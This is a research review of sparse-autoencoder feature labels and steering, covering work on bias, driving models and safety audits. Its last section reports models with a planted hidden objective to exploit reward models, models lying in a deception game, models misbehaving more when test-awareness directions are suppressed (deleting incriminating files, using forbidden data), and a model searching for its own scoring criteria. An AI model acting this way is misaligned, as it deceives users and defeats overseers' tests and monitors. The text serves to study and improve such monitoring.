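With another feature, it is harder to tell what went wrong. Its label is "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it is also active on "exposure" in photography. Steering it down removed the word from a sentence about camera settings, as expected of a feature for the word "exposure". In a text about chemical experiments, it also removed advice to wear protective glasses, which fits the hazard label better. The feature might have both roles, or the second text might have changed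 for an unrelated reason, since each prompt had only one steered text. More prompts would help, although a feature's effects can also vary between prompts.

Labels can also be too similar to tell features apart. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee. The researchers chose ten words or phrases to fit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded to each one. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. The SAE may have split one concept into overlapping features, or the features may differ in ways the labels don't describe. An engineer choosing which feature to turn off would have to test their effects, because the labels are not a reliable guide.

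### Visual features described by steering

Steering can also produce a description of a feature directly if the model can describe images. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 and InternVL3, which connect an image network to a language model. They trained SAEs on the image network, gave it a blank white image, and added one feature's direction at every position. The language model then described the image. Since the image was blank, anything specific in the description should come from the feature. Random directions and randomly chosen features gave much worse descriptions, which supports this reasoning.

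The usual alternative is to show the language model the five images that activate the feature most. A familiar problem is that the description can include other things in those images. For one feature, the top images produced the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Steering the feature on the blank image produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues then combined the methods by steering the feature while showing the model the top images, and the description became "Flowering tree branch".

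The test of each description compared the feature's activation on pictures that an image generator drew from the description with its activation on random photographs. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. These results are for top images with a heatmap showing where the feature was active.

| Method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
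| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering on a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top-activating images | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top-activating images with steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The combination did best, although steering alone did worst. Steering on the blank image was still useful as a check, because descriptions from the top images tended to score higher on this test when they were similar to the steering descriptions.

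Combining the methods left most of the errors caused by context. The team examined the 300 Gemma 3 features for which the methods differed most. With heatmaps, 125 descriptions from top images named an animal when the feature concerned the background, and adding steering reduced this only to 116. Covering the parts of each image where the feature was inactive reduced these errors to 23 without steering and 12 with it.

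All the tests in the study measure how well a description matches the images or image regions that activate a feature. Steering-based descriptions were therefore judged on how well they match a feature's inputs, and output-based descriptions also did worse by that measure in language models. Ferrando and colleagues show that evidence from steering can improve a description of what activates a feature, but they do not test how well the improved description predicts the feature's effects.

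## Features whose effects change with context or spread to other behavior

A description of a feature's effect may be correct only for the prompts someone tested, and the feature may also affect behavior that nobody measured. The best-known steering experiment, on Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, showed little sign of either problem because the inputs that activated the feature seemed to match its effect on the output.

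### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues first checked what activates the feature. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations on a scale from 0 (text unrelated to the bridge) to 3 (text the label cleanly identifies). By these grades, the strongest activations fit the label. The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. It had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

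They then steered the feature on prompts where it was inactive, and the model began to talk about the bridge. This is good evidence for the label because they had based the label only on what activates the feature. The public could try a steered version for 24 hours, and Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes some of the model's answers. When someone asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

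*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the label fits only very high activations, estimated by eye from the published graph at less than 10% of the total. At a median activation, the text counts as irrelevant to the bridge under *Scaling Monosemanticity*'s own grading. This matters most for monitoring. Shutting a model down whenever its code-error feature was active would cause many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors. It matters less for steering, which in this case used ten times the highest activation in the dataset. Templeton and colleagues also argue that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most.

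The feature's triggers and its effect therefore agree at the top of its range. But steering also affects answers well beyond the feature's subject, since the model brings up a bridge when someone asks about money, and a few conversations can't show what else has changed.

### Steering for social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, measured such changes for 29 features of the same model. Most of the features had labels related to bias, discrimination or politics. The team ran every test on every feature, so it could detect effects on subjects outside a feature's label.

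The team first looked for a range of steering strengths that left the model's abilities mostly intact. On the knowledge tests MMLU and PubMedQA, accuracy stayed fairly close to its unsteered level for steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 features. If the factor is a multiple of the feature's maximum activation, as in the earlier paper, the bridge demonstration was well outside this range.

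*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of the decline. The model completed a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". With the "gender bias awareness" feature at 5, it wrote "she" and explained that women have historically dominated nursing. At 12, it discussed women in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

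Within the usable range, several features had large effects on subjects outside their labels. The bias scores below come from BBQ, a question set covering nine kinds of social bias. The other figures are shares of answers to multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

| Feature | What the team measured | Change as the factor rose from −5 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10% |
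| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs from native workers | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |

(These seem to be percentage points, since the post also describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a 25% decrease.)

Steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias increased gender bias. The feature's label came from text that discusses gender bias, which doesn't show whether the feature makes biased answers more or less likely. The team suggests that steering made the model focus on gender, which the test counted as bias. The increase in age bias is harder to explain, because the feature doesn't necessarily activate in contexts about age.

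The pro-life feature moved answers about immigration more than five times as much as the feature about immigrants and jobs did. One explanation is that the model associates the two political positions with each other, as many people do. The appendix offers some support for this, using prompts instead of features. The model chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time when told to be generally opposed to abortion, and 16% when told to generally support abortion rights. Since ordinary instructions had a similar side effect, the association probably isn't peculiar to one SAE feature. The pattern was not perfectly regular, though, because a prompt that asked for strong support of abortion rights gave 41%.

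Some effects on other subjects were useful. Two features, one for neutrality and impartiality and one for multiple perspectives, tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, but the overall score by only about 3%. The neutrality feature slightly reduced the model's accuracy on BBQ, while the multiple-perspectives feature did not.

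The study does not report a matched control, such as steering with random directions of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the change in the age bias score came from this feature and how much came from disturbing the model in general. The scores were also noisy because the team sampled only ten answers per question. In addition, the steering acted on the user's question as well as the model's answer.

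Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, recommend steering a single feature, a group of features and a matched random direction, each at several strengths. They tried this on features whose top-activating examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Under steering, the models' output switched to a second style, a contemplative voice in Qwen3 1.7B and a collective "we" in Gemma 2 2B. The label described when the features were active, but steering at one typical strength would not have revealed the full effect.

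*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how 67 behaviors change as one behavior at a time is steered with increasing strength. The results form a table with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one. In such a table, the gender-bias feature would have positive entries under both gender bias and age bias. A researcher who measured only gender bias would miss the effect on age bias.

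### Measuring whether an effect keeps its direction

The social-bias study asked how far one feature's effects spread to other subjects. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, asked whether a feature has the same effect from one prompt to the next. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removes one feature in many contexts and compares the results:

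1. Collect up to 64 prompts on which the feature is active.
2. For each prompt, use the SAE to rebuild the layer's activations twice, once with all the active features and once with the chosen feature set to zero.
3. Run the rest of the model on both versions and subtract the logits of the complete version from those of the version without the feature. The result, Δ, lists how much the removal changed each token's logit.
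4. Divide Δ by its length to get v, which keeps the direction of the change but not its size.
5. Compare the directions for every pair of prompts.

Both versions in step 2 come from the SAE, so its reconstruction errors don't get mixed up with the effect of removing the feature. For n prompts, the directional agreement is

C = Σ_{i≠k} (vᵢ · vₖ) / (n(n − 1))

C is the average cosine between the effects of removing a feature on the logits for two different prompts. It is 1 if the removal always changes the logits in the same direction, and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. Hoang and colleagues say that a feature has one consistent direction if C is at least 0.80.

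For features that fail this test, the method checks for looser patterns. The effects might lie in opposite directions along one line, form a few separate groups, or vary within a small number of dimensions. The method classifies effects as diffuse if they spread over many dimensions, and as undefined if they fit no category.

Removing a feature subtracts a multiple of its decoder direction, so the change at the chosen layer always has the same direction. Any disagreement between prompts must therefore arise in the later layers or the final normalization.

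### Values and pointers

Hoang and colleagues expected the consistency to depend on the feature's role, which they describe with two terms from programming. A variable can hold a value, such as a number, or a pointer, which gives the location of a value stored elsewhere. A *value-like* feature concerns the same information wherever it is active. A feature for Paris, for example, could be relevant to questions about France and to a comparison of tourist destinations. A *pointer-like* feature helps perform the same operation on whatever information the prompt supplies. A feature that helps the model copy a word, for example, should promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another.

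Suppose that removing a copying feature lowers only the logit of the word to be copied. If that word is "apple" in two prompts and "car" in a third, the three pairs of effects have cosines of 1, 0 and 0, so C is 1/3. If the word is different in every prompt, C is 0, no matter how important the feature is in each one. A feature whose removal always lowers only the logit of "France" would have a C of 1.

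The team tested pointer-like and value-like features in Gemma 2 2B, using three SAEs of different designs trained on the same layer. To find pointer-like features, they had the model copy a word from a repeated random sequence, answer with an arbitrary label, complete rules about invented categories, and translate words. They kept features that were active on at least 90% of the examples for a task and on nearly all versions of the prompt. To find value-like features, they used a method that selects the features needed to change which country the model assigns to a city.

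| Features | Number tested | One consistent direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse | Undefined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

The remaining 26 value-like features had other patterns, such as opposite directions along one line. The 239 pointer-like cases may count the same feature more than once, because one feature could qualify on several tasks. Of these cases, 57 come from the translation task, which combines an operation the prompt supplies with vocabulary the model already knows.

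Few features in either group had effects in one consistent direction. The rate was higher among pointer-like features (3 of 239) than value-like ones (25 of 10,632), but three cases are too few to compare the rates with confidence. The groups differed more clearly in how many features had effects confined to a few dimensions, which was between 14% and 36% of value-like features and about 1% of pointer-like ones. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France could have related but different effects across prompts, such as making the names of other countries more likely on one and affecting words for languages on another.

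Consistent directions are rare partly because the cutoff is strict. Suppose a feature's effect on each prompt combines a part that is the same on every prompt with a part unrelated to its effects on other prompts. If the shared part makes up 70% of the squared length, C is 0.70 and the feature fails the test, but steering with it might still be fairly predictable.

Dividing every effect by its length also gives tiny effects the same weight as large ones. When the team checked its calculations, it ran the model in a number format with only two or three significant digits, so rounding could scatter the directions of very small effects. Repeating the analysis on only the larger effects would show whether this matters.

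The two groups are also less clearly defined than their names suggest. In the ReLU SAE, the method for finding value-like features selected 12,900 of about 65,000 features before the team excluded those active on too few prompts. It seems unlikely that so many mainly represent countries. The pointer-like features had to be active across prompts with many different answers, which made a single direction unlikely from the start.

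### Large effects without a fixed direction

A feature can matter a great deal even when the direction of its effect is inconsistent. In one of the tasks, each prompt sets up arbitrary rules, such as that "produce" and "smell" together call for the answer "find". The prompt then lists words that include one of the pairs, and the model has to supply the answer. Nine features in the TopK SAE met the criteria for this task. When Hoang and colleagues removed all nine at the last position of prompts the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%.

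In 20 control trials, removing nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average, so the large drop did not come simply from removing nine active features. None of the nine selected features had one consistent direction. The effects of one varied within a few dimensions, three were diffuse, and five were undefined.

The drop was sometimes smaller. On the copying task, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the ReLU SAE's selected features and 98.3% after removing its controls. But across all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the selected features hurt performance more than removing the controls.

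The directional analysis removed the nine features one at a time, but the accuracy test removed them together, so it does not show that each is important by itself. If one is missing, the other eight may be enough, or later components may compensate, as the backup heads did in GPT-2. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found, for example, that suppressing any one of a group of three features left unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three reduced the answers to placeholder text.

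A feature can have a strong effect and no fixed direction if later layers use it as a signal to perform an operation. For example, an attention head might copy a word from earlier in the prompt only when a certain feature is active. In the simplest case,

effect of the feature on the logit of token t = z if t is the word to copy, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the feature's activation, which determines how much the feature boosts the copied word. Which word is copied depends on the prompt. The rule is the same on every prompt, but boosting "apple" and boosting "car" look unrelated when we compare logits. The output score described earlier has the same limitation because it relies on a fixed list of tokens.

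GPT-2's head 10.7 is similar because its copy suppression affects different tokens in different texts. A more suitable test for a copying feature would be whether removing it lowers the logit of the correct answer, whatever that answer is. This test might find strong agreement even where C is close to zero. The directional analysis shows only that a fixed set of tokens can't describe these features' role, which may still be consistent.

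Hoang and colleagues conclude that a fixed steering vector may not be enough to control operations such as copying. That is probably right if the goal is to make the model copy a particular word, but a fixed vector may still be able to switch an operation on. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on functions that add, including functions that only call another function that adds. When they forced the feature to five times its maximum while the model read code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. We would expect the same vector to favor a different number for other inputs. This is only one example, but it suggests that steering can affect the operation consistently even when the affected tokens vary.

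The directional results come from one layer of one fairly small model, and from SAEs of a single size. The prompts were much more regular than ordinary text, in which a model may look up a fact and copy a word at the same time. The experiments measured only the final logits, so we can't tell at which layer a feature's effects begin to differ between prompts. They could be nearly the same for several layers first.

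### Crowded directions are often easier to steer

The social-bias study and the directional analysis both changed a feature to find out what it does. Predicting the result from the SAE's weights would save a lot of work. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those weights can predict how strongly a feature must be steered to make a model refuse more requests.

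The team steered each feature at strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. It then compared that strength with the average cosine between the feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbors, a measure of how crowded the feature's surroundings were.

Features in crowded areas usually needed less steering. The strongest rank correlation between crowding and the steering strength required was −0.546, for 73 features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The correlation was only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and nearly zero in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen3 8B, crowding was unrelated to the strength required among features that reached the threshold, and features that never reached it tended to be in more crowded areas.

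Even where the relationship held, it was useful only for ranking features. It explained almost none of the variation in the exact strength required, partly because the researchers tried only eight strengths. Their automatic test also missed 42.5% of refusals, mostly those without a standard phrase such as "I cannot". These misses probably made the relationship look weaker than it is.

The proposed explanation is that steering one feature also steers its neighbors. If two decoder directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.2, adding 5 units of the first also moves the activations by 5 × 0.2 = 1 unit along the second. If many neighbors promote refusal, these small changes could add up. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with a "refusal direction" as those of hard-to-steer features. But this evidence is somewhat circular, because the team defined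 the refusal direction by averaging the directions of the features it had selected for the experiment.

If the explanation is right, successful steering is weaker evidence for a feature's label than it seems. A feature might raise the refusal rate because its direction is close to those of refusal features, even if it has a different role in normal use. A good control would be to steer with a direction that has the same cosine similarities to the neighboring features but is not an SAE feature.

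If the explanation is right, features that are easy to steer could also have more side effects, since some of their neighbors may affect other behavior. Khan and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. It might explain the gender-bias feature's effect on age bias, if the directions for the two subjects are close together. If the directions are almost at right angles, the link more likely arises in later layers. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict, before any steering, how stable a feature's effect will be across contexts and how far it will spread.

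### Visual triggers and braking in a driving model

A feature's triggers may be easier to match to its effects in a model with simpler outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that plans five seconds of driving from a front-camera image, the car's recent motion, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. The model proposes 50 paths and chooses the one with the best predicted score. The team trained an SAE with 384 features on the model's last block, just before it generates the paths.

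To find visual triggers, the researchers used an image editor to turn green traffic lights red or to add stop signs or pedestrians. They kept the other inputs the same and recorded how each feature's activation changed. In one example, turning the light red changed the planned path from driving forward to stopping completely. Separately, they increased individual features and measured the change in braking. If a red light activates a feature that makes the car brake, the two results should agree.

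The features' visual responses and steering effects agreed only weakly. Among the features that responded most to each edit, the direction of the change in braking matched the visual response in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between visual response and steering effect was 0.172, so the visual response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the steering effect. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features with a clear visual response do not reliably affect braking.

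Agreement was better for some measures when the team used ordinary scenes instead of edited ones. For 270 features, the team compared how each feature's activation varied with the planned driving to the effect of increasing that feature. The correlation was 0.434 for braking, 0.686 for the car's sideways position at the end of the path, and −0.289 for curvature. Even for sideways position, the signs matched for only 60% of features, so a few features with large effects probably produced much of the correlation.

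Some individual features were much more dependable than these averages suggest. Increasing feature 137, which had the best overall score for controlling braking, led to more braking in each of the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. Most of the SAE features in the language-model study were not nearly as consistent.

The outputs partly explain the difference. More braking means the same thing in every scene, while copying a word requires a different token for each prompt. The driving study also reduced each path to a few numbers. When an effect is measured by one number, such as the change in braking, two effects can only have the same sign or opposite signs, so a feature that always increases braking would have a directional agreement of 1. The same feature might look less consistent if the researchers compared every point on the path. The location of the SAE probably helps too,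 because few steps remain between the last block and the planned path. The steering was also mild, adding at most about two standard deviations of a feature's usual activation.

A feature can have a consistent effect that doesn't match what activates it. Feature 137 belongs to a group of features that tend to be active together, and the scenes that activate this group most strongly show fast driving straight ahead, with slightly less braking than average. Someone who labeled the feature from those scenes might call it "high speed" and expect it to keep the car moving. One possible explanation for its effect on braking is that the feature gives later parts of the model information about the car's speed, and a car that seems to be going faster needs to brake harder. The feature also affected other aspects of the plan, but braking accounted for about 72% of its total effect on the six quantities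 the team measured, after adjusting for their different scales.

These experiments changed only the planned path, not an actual drive. In a moving car, braking would change the next camera image and the recorded motion, which would both affect the feature's activation.

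## Features for deception and test awareness in safety audits

Safety auditors try to find out whether a language model deceives people, pursues goals its developers did not intend, or behaves well only when it recognizes a test. They can't fully answer these questions by observing the model's behavior, because a deceptive model might behave well throughout the audit. Some auditors therefore also examine the model's features, and their conclusions can depend heavily on the labels given to a few of them.

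### A model with a planted objective

Auditing methods are easiest to judge on a model with a secret that the testers already know. Marks and colleagues built one from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its hidden objective is to do whatever it expects a *reward model* to score highly. (A reward model is a separate network that grades a language model's answers during training.)

Planting the objective took two stages. In the first, the training text included synthetic documents about an invented paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing this. An auditor who notices chocolate in strange recipes has found only one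 effect of the objective. To succeed, the auditor must discover that the model knows about these preferences and exploits them.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave this task to AI agents in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Bricken and colleagues had already found that such agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data lacked the Oxford documents. This is a problem for top-activating examples, because if an SAE has learned from the planted documents, its features may simply lead the auditor back to them. Searching the training data this way is useful if the auditor has the documents, but it shows little about how the model uses what it learned. A goal that emerged from hints scattered across many documents might have no incriminating example.

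Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own SAE only on generic text. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model, and in some runs it could also inspect SAE features or search the training data. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any combination of tools. It revealed features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. Even with accurate labels, the auditor could therefore see the individual preferences without learning their common cause.

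Searching the training data worked better. Agents that had only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that also had the second-stage data did worse. They mostly searched that data, apparently because they expected the problem to come from the later training.

### Features labeled "deception" during lies

Deception looks easier to find than a hidden objective, since SAEs have many features with labels about lying. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (*The Secret Agenda*, 2025) checked such features while models told obvious lies. They adapted a party game in which a secret faction wins if the other players elect its leader. The model gets an invented record of five rounds, learns that it is the secret leader, and must give a speech after other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody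 enforces them. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had only a few trials.

The team then used an SAE for Gemma 2 to examine the lies. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The results were similar for selected transcripts in which a simulated stock trader hid its insider trading.

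For the steering tests, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an SAE from Goodfire, and a version of the game about snails and slugs. They steered more than 100 features, many with labels about deception. The model, playing a slug, still claimed to be a snail when a feature such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was at its lowest or highest setting. The steering tool itself worked, since a feature for bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

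An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but left the model barely coherent. Amplifying a feature labeled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Amplifying one labeled "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth. One deception label therefore predicted an effect, but the grammar-labeled feature produced admissions that most of the deception features did not.

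The paper's subtitle calls current safety tools "blind", which goes further than this evidence supports. The activations came from Gemma and the steering results from Llama, so no feature went through both tests. The prompt also told the models to play ruthlessly to win, and a lie in a game may have little in common, inside the model, with the texts used to label these features. A feature that is active on news stories about fraud could be correctly labeled "deception" as a topic and still be inactive while the model deceives someone. The "gender bias awareness" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had a similar problem. Whatever the reason, an auditor who took the inactivity of these features as a sign of honesty would have been wrong.

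DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They used 149 prompts that offered Llama a chance to trade on inside information, then compared the average activation of every feature between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. The two groups separated visibly on a plot. However, the features that differed most in one of the two SAEs had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". These features may differ only because just one group contains trade orders. Legal trades would be a useful control. Their activations should resemble those of the refusals if the features track wrongdoing, and those of the illegal trades if the features track trading.

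### Suppressing deception and claims of consciousness

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found that steering such features had a large effect on a model's answers. Their experiment also used Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's SAE. They told the model to focus on its own focusing and keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked whether it was subjectively conscious, a question with no agreed answer, and told it to answer honestly. In each trial, they suppressed or amplified two to four features related to deception and roleplay.

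| Measure | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims of consciousness after the self-focus prompt | 96% | 16% |
| Claims of experience after the control prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 44% | 20% |
| Toxicity of answers to toxic prompts, from 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 2.05 |

The control prompts asked for a history of Rome or ideas about consciousness, or left out the first instruction. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

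Berg and colleagues argue that the features track honesty. If the model were playing a conscious character to please the user, amplifying the roleplay features should have produced more claims of consciousness, but it produced fewer. They suggest that the model may be roleplaying when it denies being conscious, though they do not conclude that it is conscious.

The result has several other possible explanations. Developers train commercial models to deny being conscious, and suppressing the features might weaken that training. The paper's main reply is that suppression did not make the model produce more violent, sexual or otherwise prohibited content, as a general weakening of its training should have done. This is reasonable evidence against a general weakening, but suppression could still have weakened only what the model learned to write about itself. The researchers also raise the possibility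 that the model is imitating human descriptions of introspection without representing the imitation as roleplay. In that case, suppressing roleplay features would not stop it.

With the features amplified, the model called its words "a fabrication of awareness" and described itself as a machine designed to maintain an illusion. Another possible explanation is that amplifying features for pretense simply made the model write about pretense, and its own awareness was the natural thing to call fake in that conversation. One of the features has the label "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". If the label described the feature's effect, amplification would make the model hide that it is a machine, but the model insisted that it was one.

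The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence for the honesty reading, but it is fairly weak. A model can repeat a misconception without lying, so the test measures accuracy as well as honesty. Comparing suppression with amplification also doesn't show which of the two changed the accuracy, and amplification might just have made the model worse at answering questions. Berg and colleagues do not report steering unrelated features at the same strengths, which would have shown how much of these changes was specific to the deception features.

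The game tests honesty more directly. Both studies steered a feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" in the same model. If suppressing it made the model honest, the slug should have confessed at least sometimes, but the model lied at both ends of the steering scale. This doesn't rule out that suppression makes the model more honest, because the instruction to win may have overwhelmed a modest effect. But the label and the consciousness experiment are not enough to conclude that suppressing the feature will stop a model from lying.

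### Looking for awareness of a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models that say they are being tested rarely misbehave, so tests may make them look safer than they are. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report published with the model in 2025, describes an attempt to find out whether unspoken awareness has the same effect.

The team trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared a version of the model from early in the later stages of training with the final one. They looked for features whose average activation had risen most on tests of misbehavior. Four stood out, labeled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The researchers checked the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted. On one test set, they measured activations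 only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise.

None of these labels is about tests. The feature labeled "fake or suspicious content" was active on false statements and fabricated terms, and it promoted words such as "fake" and "fraud". Reading it as evaluation awareness is an interpretation, though a natural one for prompts that really are fabricated. The features that rose most also included ones for colons in data files, word fragments and Japanese characters, which the team set aside.

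The researchers added six SAE features found in other ways, such as "living in a simulation or dream". They also built four directions from pairs of prompts. One was the difference between the model's activations on a statement that the assistant is being tested and its activations on a statement that the assistant is having a conversation. They steered the model against each of the 14 directions in scenarios that encouraged misbehavior.

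| Scenarios | Unsteered model mentions a test | Unsteered model misbehaves | Misbehavior with a direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 synthetic temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the synthetic temptations, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention a test less often, but for most directions misbehavior rose to only 1% to 5%, or did not rise. As a control, the team steered along ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of a test by less and never caused misbehavior. If each control covered all 100 prompts, there were 0 cases in 1,000, so rates of 8% or 9% are very unlikely to come from merely disturbing the model.

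The random-feature control is better than what most steering experiments have, but it matches the chosen features only in size. The four directions built from prompts had different lengths, so the random features are not a matched control for them. Random features are also likely to be irrelevant to the scenarios. A stricter comparison would suppress features that are just as active on these prompts but have nothing to do with tests.

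A direction might also combine awareness of the test with something ethical. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the features seem to concern good or bad behavior. This argument is less convincing for a feature that promotes the word "fraud", since a model that is less ready to see fraud might falsify a record whether or not it thinks the record is real. One transcript counts against this explanation, because the model recognized a violation and went ahead anyway. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it trained a system on real user data marked "do not use" and stated that this violated the policy.

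In another example, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. It deleted them when the direction for testing was suppressed, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model did not reason about the deletion, whereas the unsteered model usually reasons about its actions when it misbehaves, so the steering may have partly disrupted its reasoning.

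The natural activations gave a much weaker result than the steering. The team took ten responses from the earlier version of the model to each of 100 prompts and tested whether the four features' activations predicted which responses would be bad. Among responses that did not mention a test, they did so only slightly better than chance. Steering these features can affect misbehavior, but they seem to explain little of its ordinary variation. Anthropic concludes that awareness accounts for part of the model's good behavior in tests. The evidence supports that, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how large that part is, because the team chose steering strengths that made the effects as large as possible without garbling the output.

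### Features for wrongdoing in later models

By April 2026, Anthropic was using such features for routine monitoring, according to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An automated system chose SAE features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behavior. It flagged a training transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Another step removed groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. The need for this step suggests that an active deception feature does not always mean the model is deceiving someone.

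Some of the flags were clearly useful. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score, as the transcript confirms. Another case depends more on whether the feature's label is accurate. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered this. Anthropic worries that training on the episode could teach the model to ignore a restriction even when it represents doing so as morally wrong. The feature may equally have responded to something less specific, such as doing a thing in an unapproved way. Its activation was a good reason to read the transcript, which revealed the bug, but it doesn't show by itself that the model classed the act as immoral.

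The same card describes a direct conflict between features' labels and the effects of steering with them. Features related to forbidden actions were often active while the model carried out those actions. When the team steered with these features, the actions became more likely in some contexts and less likely in others. The proposed explanation for the decrease is that a stronger signal of wrongdoing can lead the model to be cautious or refuse. Suppressing these features to prevent wrongdoing might therefore remove a signal that was restraining the model.

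Emotion directions also had effects that would be hard to predict from their names. Directions for positive emotions became more active before destructive actions and made them more likely, while directions for negative emotions made them less likely. An auditor looking for anger or distress would therefore have been monitoring the wrong signals. These experiments used earlier versions of the model, which Anthropic believes took destructive actions more often than the final version.

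Two later cards, from June 2026, distinguish a model's internal representations from its behavior. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's representations can largely separate tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has had only modest effects on its behavior so far. It also reports signs that Claude Mythos 5 is aware of breaking rules even as it takes reckless or destructive actions for a user.

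### Putting activations into words

A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) does away with fixed labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the list of activations h from one layer at one token and writes a short text z about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to rebuild h. Training rewards texts that make the rebuilt list ĥ close to the original. The measure of success is

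share of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 1 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the share is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

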